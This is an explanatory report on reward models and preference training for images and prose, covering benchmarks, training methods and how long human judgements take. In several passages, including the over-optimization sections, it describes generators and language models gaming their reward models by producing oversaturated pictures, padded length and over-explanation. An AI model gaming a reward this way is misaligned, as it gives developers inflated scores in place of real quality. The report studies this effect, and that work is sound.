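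Reddit votes reflect the taste of one community, and they also depend on humour, timing and an author's reputation. Fein and colleagues partly controlled for timing by using only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. They also found that introspection, witty or dark dialogue and warm family scenes predicted more votes, while long explanations of an invented world predicted fewer. A scorer that learned these preferences might give Ruth's story a higher score for its dry dialogue but a lower one for leaving out the reconciliation between father and son.

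The 78% also drops on new material. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their classifier to find the best and worst story for each prompt. Online raters preferred the "best" story 56.4% of the time, a weak result for a comparison between the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories. The 2025 version of *LitBench* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance in this experiment.

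### Professional writers' edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues used edits as their source of preferences instead. Professional writers had edited 1,282 AI-written paragraphs to remove problems such as clichés and needless explanation, and had scored each paragraph before and after. The researchers assumed the edited version was better and trained their Writing Quality Reward Models (WQRM) on 1,000 of these before-and-after pairs. An edit is more informative than a choice between two unrelated stories because most of the text stays the same, so the differences show what the writer objected to.

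The best WQRM, a small classifier, averaged 74.3% over five sets of writing judgements. One set pairs human writing with AI writing, and an AI-text detector scored 100% on it, so the human text must be the labelled winner every time. WQRM's 99.8% on that set may show only that it can recognize AI prose, and its average on the other four sets is 67.9%. GPT-4o, used as a zero-shot judge, chose the human text in just 7.5% of the human-AI pairs and averaged 40.9% overall. Without those pairs it averages 49%, so its strong preference for AI prose explains why it did worse than guessing.

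WQRM did better than the Reddit classifier when people checked its choices. Nine professional writers ranked AI drafts and edited versions of them, and their preferences matched WQRM's scores 66% of the time. When two scores differed by half a point or less on the ten-point scale, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time, which is little better than chance. This rose to 80% when the gap was more than three points.

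Scorers trained on one kind of judgment often fail on another. When Fein and colleagues ran their Reddit classifier on the same five sets, it scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth, which compares passages by award-winning authors with imitations by writing students. *STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scorers could pick the best of four stories. WQRM was right 24% of the time, about the same as guessing, while GPT-4o reached 66.3% and the paper's own classifier, trained on about 100,000 story pairs, reached 75.0%. GPT-4o probably had some advantage, because other language models proposed most of the rankings before people checked them.

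### Why the studies disagree about reasoning

In *LitBench*, Fein and colleagues trained generative reward models to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, using explanations from GPT-4.1 as examples. This lowered accuracy from about 78% to 72%.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, report the opposite for a storytelling reward model developed at Alibaba. They started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had judged, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the better story in each pair and explain why. They kept about 1,400 explanations from cases where Gemini chose the same story as the screenwriter regardless of which story came first, and trained the model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, plus other pairs for which several language models agreed on the better story. On 500 new pairs judged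 by screenwriters, the largest version picked the story the screenwriters preferred 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a classifier of the same size.

The table gives the best result for each kind of scorer, in percent:

| Test | Source of the verdicts | Guessing | Classifier | Generative reward model | Zero-shot judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, English | Trained annotators | 50 | 62.6 | 81.8 | 68.7 |
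| Fein and colleagues | Reddit votes | 50 | 78 | 78 | 73 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Mostly experts | 50 | 74.3 | 70.2 | 64.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Screenwriters | 50 | 54.1 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| Xia and colleagues | Language models, checked by people | 25 | 75.0 | – | 66.3 |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the models learned to reason. Fein and colleagues used only imitation. An explanation can run to hundreds of tokens while the verdict takes one, so imitation mostly rewards a model for matching its teacher's wording. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several explanations for the same pair, and training increases the probability of those that end in the right verdict. This second stage raised the accuracy of Li and colleagues' largest model from 63.1% to 68.3%.

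*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) compared the two methods. A judge with 4 billion parameters scored 60.0% before training, 64.7% after imitating a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. At every size tested, judges trained with reinforcement learning also beat judges that answered immediately. But the judges that answered immediately learned by ordinary supervised training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The scores measure agreement with labels from a 32-billion-parameter model rather than from people, and that model matched Reddit's votes in 79% of pairs. When Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train writing models, the judges that answered immediately usually gave better results, so the most accurate judge is not necessarily the best one to train with.

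The amount of data also seems to matter. Chakrabarty and colleagues had only 1,000 training pairs, and training a large Llama model to imitate written explanations raised its accuracy from 57.6% to 67.3%. With so few pairs, an explanation of why one paragraph is better may add information that the verdicts lack. Fein and colleagues had over 40 times as many pairs, so their models could learn much more from the verdicts alone. But Chakrabarty and colleagues' small classifier, which writes no explanation, beat all their Llama models.

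The training data may also explain why classifiers did so badly in Li and colleagues' experiment. Much of it was verdicts by language models, and the screenwriters had judged only about a tenth as many pairs as Fein and colleagues used. None of these studies shows that a scorer must reason to judge prose well, though reasoning can help when training rewards correct verdicts or when human judgements are scarce.

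### Language models as judges of poems

General language models can judge writing well without special training when they compare many texts at once. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) used 90 poems in three equal groups. The first group came from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, the second from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and the third from a beginners' forum, where the poems had received no positive feedback. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o rank random sets of 15 poems, repeated this 100 times, and averaged each poem's results.

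Claude's ranking for quality had a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking by place of publication, and GPT-4o's had a correlation of 0.82. In an earlier experiment with the same poems, lay readers' quality ratings had a correlation of −0.33, which means they tended to prefer the beginners' poems. Their highest correlation was 0.38, for novelty.

The comparison makes the models look better than they are for two reasons. First, it averages about 17 rankings per poem, which cancels many errors. When Claude sorted poems into the three groups one at a time, it was right only 60% of the time. Second, the instructions were to list each poem by author and title, so the models apparently saw the poets' names and could have recognized a published poet, or even a poem from their training data.

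The experiment treats magazine editors' choices as the correct answers, so "better than lay readers" means better at predicting where a poem appeared. The lay readers had different tastes from the editors and were not necessarily wrong. A model that matches the editors almost perfectly would be a poor guide to which poems these readers enjoyed.

Newer work suggests that judges are more reliable when the task is more specific. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) tests whether judges can tell how well a text meets detailed requirements, which is closer to prompt-following than to taste. Its trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 94.6 out of 100 on a correlation measure, close to the human annotators' 95.7, and a general 72-billion-parameter model scored 93.6.

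Vague criteria cause more trouble. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (September 2026) examined two families of small models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The training made the models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges. It also led them to favour longer stories and stories in one of the two answer positions, and "more creative" no longer had a stable meaning in their judgments. If Ruth asked such a judge to pick the more creative harbour story, its choice might have little to do with what she meant.

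Most of the general models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the best judges of late 2026 perform. More capable judges would not fix the problems with the labels.

### Which figures can be compared with those for images?

The fairest comparison is between scorers tested on the same kind of judgment they learned from. For images, ImageReward reached 65.1% and HPSv3 76.9% on their own tests. For text, Li and colleagues' model reached 68.3% and the Reddit classifier 78%. These similar ranges give no sign that people's average preferences are harder to learn in text, but they don't show that the two media are equally hard either. The HPSv3 researchers trained on pairs with near-unanimous votes, while Fein and colleagues dropped pairs with close vote totals, and there is no common scale for how much easier each filter made the task.

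WritingPreferenceBench's 52.7% is better compared with the LAION predictor's score of about 51% on recent images than with HPSv3's 76.9%. The classifiers behind the 52.7% had not trained on pairs like the benchmark's, and the LAION predictor was also built for different material. Xia and colleagues' figures need a separate baseline because guessing gives 25% on their test. The correlations for poems, like those for rankings of image generators, are weak evidence about a single choice between two outputs.

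Image scorers may work better on new material than text scorers do. HPSv3 predicted which of two recent images had the higher average rating in about 68% of pairs, while the Reddit classifier was near chance on four of its five outside tests and WQRM was at chance in Xia and colleagues' test. But the outside tests for text changed more than the material being scored. The Reddit classifier was trained on forum users' votes but tested mostly against experts' verdicts, often on AI prose, which was not in its training data. HPSv3 was both trained and tested on AI images and ordinary raters' choices.

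## What does training on these scores do to pictures and to prose?

A developer can use a scorer without retraining the generator by making many outputs and keeping those with the highest scores. Xu and colleagues tried this with ImageReward on prompts that had 9, 25 or 64 pictures each, and annotators preferred its selections to random ones about 77% of the time. The closest result for text is weaker, with raters only narrowly preferring the stories the Reddit classifier scored highest to those it scored lowest. Part of this difference may be because the pictures came from early image generators and often had obvious faults.

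Selection takes a lot of computation, because the generator has to make dozens of pictures for each one the user sees. Developers therefore usually change the generator itself.

### Emu and its 2,000 pictures

The simplest method needs no scorer during training. In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) at Meta took an image generator trained on 1.1 billion captioned images and fine-tuned it on 2,000 pictures. They used automatic filters, including an aesthetic score and the number of likes, to reduce billions of images to 200,000. Annotators cut these to 20,000, and specialists who knew the principles of photography chose the final 2,000. Fine-tuning lasted at most 15,000 steps of 64 pictures, or about 480 passes through the set. The researchers stopped there even though the loss was still falling, because longer training damaged the model's ability to draw other things.

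Annotators found Emu's pictures more appealing than its untuned version's in 82.9% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 91.2% on another. Emu beat SDXL, a leading open generator at the time, in 68.4% and 71.3% of comparisons. Most of the gain came from very few pictures. In a smaller test, the untuned model beat SDXL in 24.8% of comparisons, a version tuned on 100 pictures in 60.3%, and one tuned on 2,000 in 67.0%. A hundred pictures are too few to teach a model what things look like. Dai and colleagues think the untuned model could already make beautiful pictures, and that tuning restricts it to beautiful ones.

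The specialists judged beauty by guidelines that asked for vibrant colours and strong contrast, and warned against dim light, overly simple backgrounds and one dominant colour. Ruth's grey harbour with its single boat would probably have failed. The annotators who judged appeal did not see the prompts, so a picture gained nothing by matching the user's request. For fine-tuning, the researchers also raised a noise setting that encourages high contrast to five times its strength at the end of pre-training. Some of Emu's advantage may therefore come from this setting and not from the chosen pictures.

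### From the score back to the pixels

A reward model can do more than rank finished pictures. A picture is a grid of continuous numbers, and the reward model computes its score from them by smooth operations. Calculus can therefore show how the score would change if any pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The same calculation can continue backwards through the generator to its weights:

∂r/∂θ = ∂r/∂x · ∂x/∂θ

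Here r is the score, x is the picture and θ is the generator's weights. The result, called the gradient, gives the direction to change the weights to raise the score. A single picture of a harbour is therefore enough to find out both that its score is low and which small changes would raise it.

The generator makes a picture in tens of denoising steps, and storing every step for the backward calculation takes a lot of memory. Xu and colleagues' Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL) avoids this by calculating the gradient through only one step. They found that ImageReward's scores did not separate good pictures from bad ones in the first 15 of 40 denoising steps, but usually did from step 30 onwards. ReFL therefore runs the process normally up to a random point in the last ten steps. The generator then predicts the finished picture in one step, ImageReward scores this prediction, and the gradient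 goes back through that step. To limit drift, ReFL also keeps training the generator on ordinary captioned pictures.

In 2023, annotators preferred Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained with ReFL to the original in 58.8% of comparisons on real users' prompts and 58.5% on a set of harder prompts. The gain was much smaller than Emu's, but the two studies used different generators and different rules for comparing pictures.

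Later that year, *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which sends the gradient back through all 50 steps of the process. To save memory, it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, a technique known as LoRA. Going back through only the last step worked better than going through all 50, because the gradient tended to explode over a long chain. Xu and colleagues had found last-step training unstable, but Clark and colleagues' version slightly beat ReFL, so the success of last-step training probably depends on details of the set-up.

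DRaFT raised scores from the LAION predictor more than 200 times as fast as an earlier method that did not use the gradient. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey of the field, also describes methods that use the gradient as clearly faster. But with enough training on the LAION score, Clark and colleagues' generator ended up making very similar pictures. The style also depended on the reward model. HPSv2 led to more colourful and less photorealistic images, and a generator trained on a mixture of rewards sometimes added detail when the prompt asked for something simple. Clark and colleagues mainly compared methods by their reward scores, which do not measure whether people liked the extra colour.

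They also found a simple way to undo some of the damage, which is to multiply the additional weights by a number between 0 and 1. Lowering the number moves the pictures smoothly from the tuned style back to the original. This limited overfitting to the reward better than early stopping or the KL penalty did. Ruth could use it to reduce the influence of the average user's taste, but not to replace that taste with her own.

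### Why text needs a different method

A language model produces separate words, which can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. After "The boat was", the next word might be "empty" or "gone", but no word is a hundredth of the way from one to the other. A reward model for text turns words into continuous numbers internally, and its gradient can point to better numbers, but these usually don't correspond to any word. The reward model also normally scores only complete texts. Half of Ruth's story might be promising, but the story's score depends on whether the father and son make up at the end.

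Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by using only the score, not its gradient. The model writes a story y for a prompt x, the reward model scores it, and training changes the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually chose:

gradient of E[r(x, y)] = E[ r(x, y) · Σ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

The sum runs over the tokens, and ∇ log π is the direction that makes a token more probable. Developers usually subtract a typical score from r, so training makes a story's tokens more probable if the story scores above average and less probable if it scores below. All 400 tokens of a 300-word story share the same score. If the opening is excellent and the last line is mawkish, training pushes both in the same direction, and it takes many stories to show which helped.

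Text is easier in one respect, because a language model can compute the exact probability of each text it writes by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities. Xu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model provides no such figure for a finished picture, so developers could not simply copy the method from text.

The probability that a diffusion model produces a particular picture is hard to compute. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) solved this by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. Each step adds noise from a normal distribution, so its probability has a simple formula. The paper's method, DDPO, adds up the log-probabilities of the steps, as language model training does for tokens. The reward arrives only after the last step.

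Because DDPO does not need a gradient from the scorer, it can train on any numerical score, even the size of the image file. When Black and colleagues trained a generator on the LAION predictor's scores, using prompts for 45 common animals, it switched from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. In another experiment, they rewarded pictures that a second model could describe accurately. Nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like, although nobody had asked for cartoons and style was not part of the reward. They suggest that scenes such as animals riding bicycles may appear mostly in cartoons in the training data, or that the second model may recognize cartoons more easily.

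### Reinforcement learning for newer image generators

Many newer image generators use flow matching, which learns a direct path from noise to a picture. The starting noise determines the whole path, so the generator does not try alternatives along the way. Reinforcement learning depends on comparing the scores of different choices, so *Flow-GRPO* (2025) and *DanceGRPO* (2025) both add fresh noise during generation, with a correction that keeps the overall range of pictures the same.

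Both also borrow Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from language models. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures, and training compares each score with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Aᵢ is called the advantage. Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limits on each update keep the model from changing too quickly. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that a picture's advantage is the same at every step of generating it. Pictures therefore have the same problem as Ruth's story, in which a good opening and a bad ending share one score.

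DanceGRPO applies this to image and video generators, with rewards for aesthetics, motion and match with the prompt. *AdaGRPO* (2026) refines the approach further and outperforms both earlier methods in most of its tests, including on HPSv2 and HPSv3 scores. In its examples, a warrior gains intricate ornament and a sneaker gains vivid, glowing elements. These tests show that the methods are getting better at raising scores, but whether added ornament improves a picture depends on the viewer's taste.

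Some image generators produce discrete tokens, as language models do, and developers train them in much the same way. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this training to two such generators. For each prompt, a language model wrote a checklist of ten criteria, such as the number of objects or the legibility of lettering, then marked each picture against it. The reward was the share of criteria that the picture met. On a test of prompt-following, the larger generator's score rose from 76.2% to 84.7%, compared with 80.4% when HPSv2 supplied the reward. Most of the criteria concern correctness, but a developer could add a criterion of taste, such as muted colours.

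### Direct preference optimization for text and images

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, give the standard loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) on text, which for one pair is:

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(yw | x) / π₀(yw | x)] − β · log[π(yl | x) / π₀(yl | x)] )

Here yw is the text the person chose, yl is the text they rejected, π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed copy from before training. Instead of using a reward model's score, the formula scores each text as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π₀. The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

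Suppose Ruth chose the dry story. Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the dry story twice as likely and the sentimental one half as likely, the loss at β = 0.1 falls to 0.63. The loss uses only stories that have already been judged, so the model doesn't have to write anything during training. But this also means that training includes no verdicts on the kind of story the model writes after its style has changed.

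Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, carries this over to pictures. Since the probability of a picture is hard to compute, it uses the generator's skill at removing noise instead. It adds noise to the chosen and rejected pictures and measures e, the squared error in the generator's estimate of that noise. A small error means that the generator treats the picture as a likely one:

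loss = −log σ( −w · [ (e(xw) − e₀(xw)) − (e(xl) − e₀(xl)) ] )

The chosen picture is xw and the rejected one is xl. The errors of the generator in training are written e, those of the fixed copy are written e₀, and w is a positive weight that plays the role of β. The loss falls when, relative to the copy, the generator gets better at restoring the chosen picture or worse at restoring the rejected one. Raters preferred a version of SDXL tuned this way to ordinary SDXL in about 70% of comparisons on a standard set of prompts.

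Ren and colleagues criticize D3PO, a related method that generates its own pairs of pictures and applies the verdict on the finished pictures to every denoising step. Early steps mostly settle the layout and later ones the texture. If Ruth chose a harbour for its empty space, her choice is little evidence about the quality of the ripples, but the later steps receive the same verdict. Ren and colleagues measured unfinished pictures and found that the more promising one sometimes ended up as the worse picture. They also prove that when the two pictures develop separately, the update can push the generator towards the rejected one. Their alternative makes both candidates from the same unfinished picture and compares them at each step. It achieved higher reward scores than earlier methods.

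### What preference training did for writing

One of the first experiments in training language models on human preferences was about style. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, a small model by current standards, to continue passages from books with more physical description. The training needed only about 5,000 human choices, and the people who made them preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. The goal was easy to learn, since adding smells and colours makes almost any passage more descriptive, but the experiment shows how quickly a model can take on a requested style.

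Preference training became standard with InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI's labellers preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85% of the time. Most of that advantage came from following instructions, which GPT-3 often failed to do. DPO then gave similar results with a simpler training procedure. In a 2023 test, people preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to those from reinforcement learning 58% of the time. Neither figure measures how much preference training improves stories from a model that already follows instructions well.

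Developers have since trained models on rewards designed specifically for writing. Writing-Zero, a method from 2025, compares each draft with another from the same group instead of scoring it separately. Its developers report steady improvement and less reward hacking than with ordinary scores. In 2026, *POLARIS* and *UniCreative* used the scoring guides and pairwise judges described earlier. But Raychev and colleagues found that a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better writer.

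### When the score rises and the quality falls

Some of the clearest evidence of over-training on images comes from human ratings of RAFT, a rival method to ReFL. RAFT generates pictures, fine-tunes the generator on the ones the reward model scores highest, and repeats. Xu and colleagues ran it with ImageReward as the reward model. After one round, annotators preferred its pictures to the original generator's 49.9% of the time. This fell to 30.9% after two rounds and 21.0% after three.

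Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, studied the same problem in newer generators. When they trained the generator FLUX.1-dev to maximize HPSv2's score, the score kept rising, but the pictures became severely oversaturated after about 160 steps. With a different reward model, UnifiedReward, the pictures drifted towards an unnatural darkness instead. The glossy look is therefore not an inevitable result of preference training. Each reward model has its own biases, and the generator learns to exploit them. (Users have also rejected images optimized for the newer HPSv3.)

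Wang and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose four pictures of a harbour score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. The differences may be noise, but the standard deviation is tiny too, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give exactly the same advantages. The generator therefore learns as much from a trivial difference as from a large one. If HPSv2 consistently gives slightly higher scores to more saturated pictures, training pushes the generator strongly towards saturation.

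Their solution, Pref-GRPO, has a model compare every pair of pictures in the group. Each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Wang and colleagues say this spreads the rewards out and makes training less sensitive to noise. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because GRPO also divides the win rates by their standard deviation. If the four harbours have a clear order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which give the same four advantages as before.

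Win rates do make a difference when one picture has an unusually high score. If the scores are 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.330, the ordinary method gives the last picture an advantage of 1.73 and the other three about −0.5 to −0.7. With win rates, the last picture's advantage is 1.34. A picture that exploits a flaw in the reward model to get a very high score therefore has less influence. Wang and colleagues found that converting UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates was enough to greatly reduce the drift towards darkness, which supports this explanation.

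Converting scores to win rates accounted for little of Pref-GRPO's numerical gain. On a test of how well pictures match their prompts, FLUX.1-dev scored 61.3, and training on UnifiedReward's scores raised this to 63.6. Converting those scores to win rates added only 0.7 points, while Pref-GRPO, which also used a different reward model, reached 69.5. Training on HPSv2 lowered the result to 58.8, and the score for following the requested style fell from 83.9 to 75.2.

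The generator trained on HPSv2 also scored higher than the original generator on PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, even though its pictures tended to be oversaturated. These reward models learned from similar kinds of human choices and may all give higher scores to vivid colour. Agreement among several reward models is therefore weak evidence that people will like the pictures. Wang and colleagues also used reward models, not people, to measure the picture quality of Pref-GRPO.

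### Padded and ornate prose

Language models show the same pattern. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then trained language models on the smaller ones' scores and found that quality, as measured by the large model, followed a simple curve:

quality gained = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is not the strength of the KL penalty). Quality rises to a peak and then falls, even as the smaller model's score continues to rise. A larger reward model or more training data delays the decline.

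In text, the easiest flaw to exploit is often the reward model's preference for length. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained language models with length as the only reward and reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary preference training had given. This suggests that part of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. Writing-Zero lists over-explanation as another common result, in which the model adds unnecessary commentary to its answer.

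Preference training may plausibly make prose more ornate, but this effect is less well measured. Raters making quick comparisons can easily notice a metaphor or a sensory detail, but it takes more care to notice that a metaphor makes no sense, so they may reward the attempt. OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment shows that a model can learn to add description when raters ask for it, but not that asking raters to choose the better story would have the same effect. Developers can count length and balance the training pairs for it, but they have no comparable count for ornateness, since one reader may find a metaphor fresh and another may find it overwritten.

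A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits all these effects, but it also limits real improvements, because it penalizes unusual stories whether they are better or just exploit the reward model. Preference training can also reduce variety without any reward hacking, as in the example of the blazing harbours.

### Krea's case for an opinionated model

Krea, a company that makes image-generation tools, released FLUX.1 Krea in 2025 to get away from the typical look of AI pictures. Krea argues in its technical write-up that developers concentrated on benchmarks, such as whether a model can render text or draw a horse riding an astronaut, and neglected the messier, more varied look of early generators. They also chose their training images with the same few scorers. Krea found that the LAION predictor also gives higher scores to bright images, blurred backgrounds and soft textures.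 Such a scorer is useful for removing bad pictures, but training a generator on the scorer's top-rated pictures gives the generator the same biases.

Krea mainly objects to averaging people's tastes. Choices from many different people help with anatomy, lettering and prompt-following, because these have right answers, but for aesthetics Krea considers it almost adversarial to mix people with different tastes. So it started from a version of FLUX without the usual finishing and tuned it on pictures and preferences that fitted its own artistic direction.

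A higher average win rate can be the wrong goal, because an opinionated model could lose to a blander one in a survey of the general public and still be the better choice for people who share its taste. But Krea chose its model's taste, which may not match the user's. Ruth gains a good deal without giving any feedback if she happens to like the same natural light and imperfect textures. Otherwise, she needs a different model that someone has already made. Emu's results suggest that making one need not take much data, since 100 well-chosen pictures were enough to change its style substantially.

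The same approach could work for prose, where a publisher or a group of readers could tune a model to a style they agree on. This would avoid averaging, but it would still be difficult to judge whether a long story works.

### Current prose in blind tests

Readers who don't know which of two passages a machine wrote now disagree about which is better. In a recent quiz, the New York Times paired five short passages by human writers, among them Cormac McCarthy and Carl Sagan, with passages on similar themes by Anthropic's Claude. One reader who discussed the quiz online had chosen the human passage every time. Another preferred Claude's literary fiction and science writing, but the human author's fantasy. These individual opinions don't give a win rate, but they show that some attentive readers prefer a current model's prose to that of celebrated authors, at least for a paragraph.

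Readers often disagreed about the same sentences. In Claude's fantasy passage, curing a fever apparently makes it return somewhere else. Two readers found this senseless, while a third took it as a rule of the invented world that illness can only move. In the literary passage, a boy asks his grandfather about a ruined church roof. One reader thought every sentence was necessary and preferred the passage to McCarthy's lines on war. Another reader considered McCarthy's lines far stronger.

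The quiz tests a narrow skill. Claude's passages followed the mood and often the content of the human ones, so the human authors had already supplied much of the idea. Some readers may have recognized a famous book. The human passages also came from longer works, and one reader suspected that Sagan's argument had suffered from the cut. On the other hand, a paragraph is too short to reveal whether a model repeats the same devices for 300 pages or can bring a plot to a satisfying end. (Fine-tuning a model on one author's books is a different test again, because it changes the model and not just the prompt.)

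The readers also disagreed about what caused the weaknesses. The one who chose all five human passages blamed preference training, and expected that fine-tuning on good prose without the usual mannerisms would fix the weaknesses. Another blamed a lack of skill rather than a choice of style, because the model was clearly trying to write metaphors and failing. They could both be right if training rewards metaphors more reliably than it rewards making sense. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same readers stories from one model before and after preference training, and check that both versions had followed the prompt equally well.

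## How much faster is it to judge an image, and does speed explain the gap?

People can tell almost at once whether they find a picture beautiful. In *Dynamic neural representations of scene beauty are relatively unaffected by stimulus timing* (Nara, Becker and colleagues, 2026), 29 people saw 100 photographs of natural scenes for a tenth of a second at a time and rated each one's beauty. Their average ratings correlated at 0.93 with those from an earlier experiment, in which people saw the same photographs for 1.45 seconds. Differences in the viewers' brain activity began to match the beauty ratings within 200 milliseconds.

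The correlation is so high partly because half the photographs had very good ratings on photography websites and the other half had poor ones, and because each viewer saw every photograph seven times. Averaging over viewers also removes their individual differences, so the result shows that a glance is enough to judge a photograph by shared taste, but not that it is enough for each viewer's private taste.

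*Beauty at a glance* (Brielmann, Vale and Pelli, 2017) came closer to testing private taste, because its 21 participants brought some pictures that they found "movingly beautiful". They looked at each picture for 1, 6, 15 or 30 seconds and reported their pleasure throughout by spreading two fingers on a touchscreen. Pleasure was about as strong after one second as after 30, and the correlation between viewing time and the final judgment of beauty was only 0.10. However, the participants had already formed opinions of the pictures they brought.

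For unfamiliar pictures, a few seconds may be safer. *Swipes and Saves*, an article on how people judge phone photographs, says that first appraisals become robust at about six seconds and that deep, absorbing experiences of art take longer. Brielmann and colleagues note that museum visitors look at a painting for about half a minute on average, which suggests that people want more from a picture than a quick judgment.

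Readers can also dislike a sentence at once, but they can't judge a whole text until they have read it. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. At 238 words a minute, a pair of 150-word passages takes 76 seconds to read and a pair of 3,000-word stories takes 25 minutes. The fiction rate shortens these times by less than a tenth.

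### How long annotators take

Comparing two pictures takes longer than a glance, partly because annotators often have to read a prompt too. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, tracked the eyes of 30 people as they chose between AI images. Each choice took 11.0 seconds on average, but people spent only about 4.4 seconds of that looking at the pictures. The choices were fairly hard because the researchers had left out pictures with severe faults.

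People choose faster when they aren't shown a prompt. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) describes a phone-based service on which a session of up to three image pairs took 12.5 seconds, or about four seconds a pair if the session had all three. The service collected over two million votes within days, including answers to two other kinds of question.

Judging time depends on the task as well as the medium. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), annotators took 106 seconds to choose between two sets of pictures. Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) found in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* that people took 27.3 seconds per item to score paintings directly, but 10.7 seconds to compare them. That study had only five participants.

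Even short text takes longer to judge than an image. Annotators in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) took 61.5 seconds to choose between two summaries of a few dozen words each, probably because they also had to read the original post. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long answers to a difficult question took 419 seconds.

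The best timings for stories come from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which seven students compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each. The median time per pair, including answering six questions about it, was 108 seconds for the fastest student and 418 seconds for the slowest. Reading both stories at Brysbaert's rate for fiction would take about four minutes, so the fastest student, who was also a professional reader, must have read more than twice as fast.

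The reading-speed estimate of 76 seconds per pair is near the bottom of the range implied by LiteraryTaste, the dataset of choices between 150-word passages. Chung and colleagues expected 100 pairs and a survey to take two to five hours. Reading 100 pairs at the average 238 words a minute takes 2.1 hours, while someone who needed five hours may have spent close to three minutes on each pair. Chung and colleagues also removed two people who took less than 10 seconds per pair because they seemed to be paying no attention, though 10 seconds would be an ordinary time for comparing two pictures.

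### Information per hour

The number of choices per hour overstates how much a model can learn, because people do not always make the same choice twice. Information theory offers a correction. If a person repeats a choice with probability p, and a model has no idea beforehand which output the person will choose, then one choice gives this much information about the next choice on the same pair:

information = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

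The unit is the bit. Someone who always repeats a choice provides 1 bit each time, and someone who tosses a coin provides none.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a value of p for text. Ten people compared chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 pairs, so each choice provided only 0.10 bits. When they had first called one answer much better, they preferred it again 73.9% of the time, which gives 0.17 bits. When they had called it slightly better, they preferred it again 58.6% of the time, which gives 0.02 bits, or about an eighth as much information.

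These values are rough because, with only 75 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, which corresponds to 0.01 to 0.26 bits. The answers differed mainly in whether they used personal details about the user, rather than in literary style.

This report has no equally direct figure for images. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some AI images again after six months, and the two sets of ratings agreed moderately (weighted kappa of 0.54). But the annotator was rating single images, and the changes of mind concerned errors in how the images represented a community.

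The table is therefore based on the assumption that people repeat 68% of their choices in both media. It uses the measured 11 seconds for pictures, and for text it includes only reading time, at 238 words a minute.

| Pair | Time per pair | Pairs per hour | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pictures and a prompt | 11 seconds | 327 | 31 |
| Two 150-word passages | 76 seconds | 48 | 4.6 |
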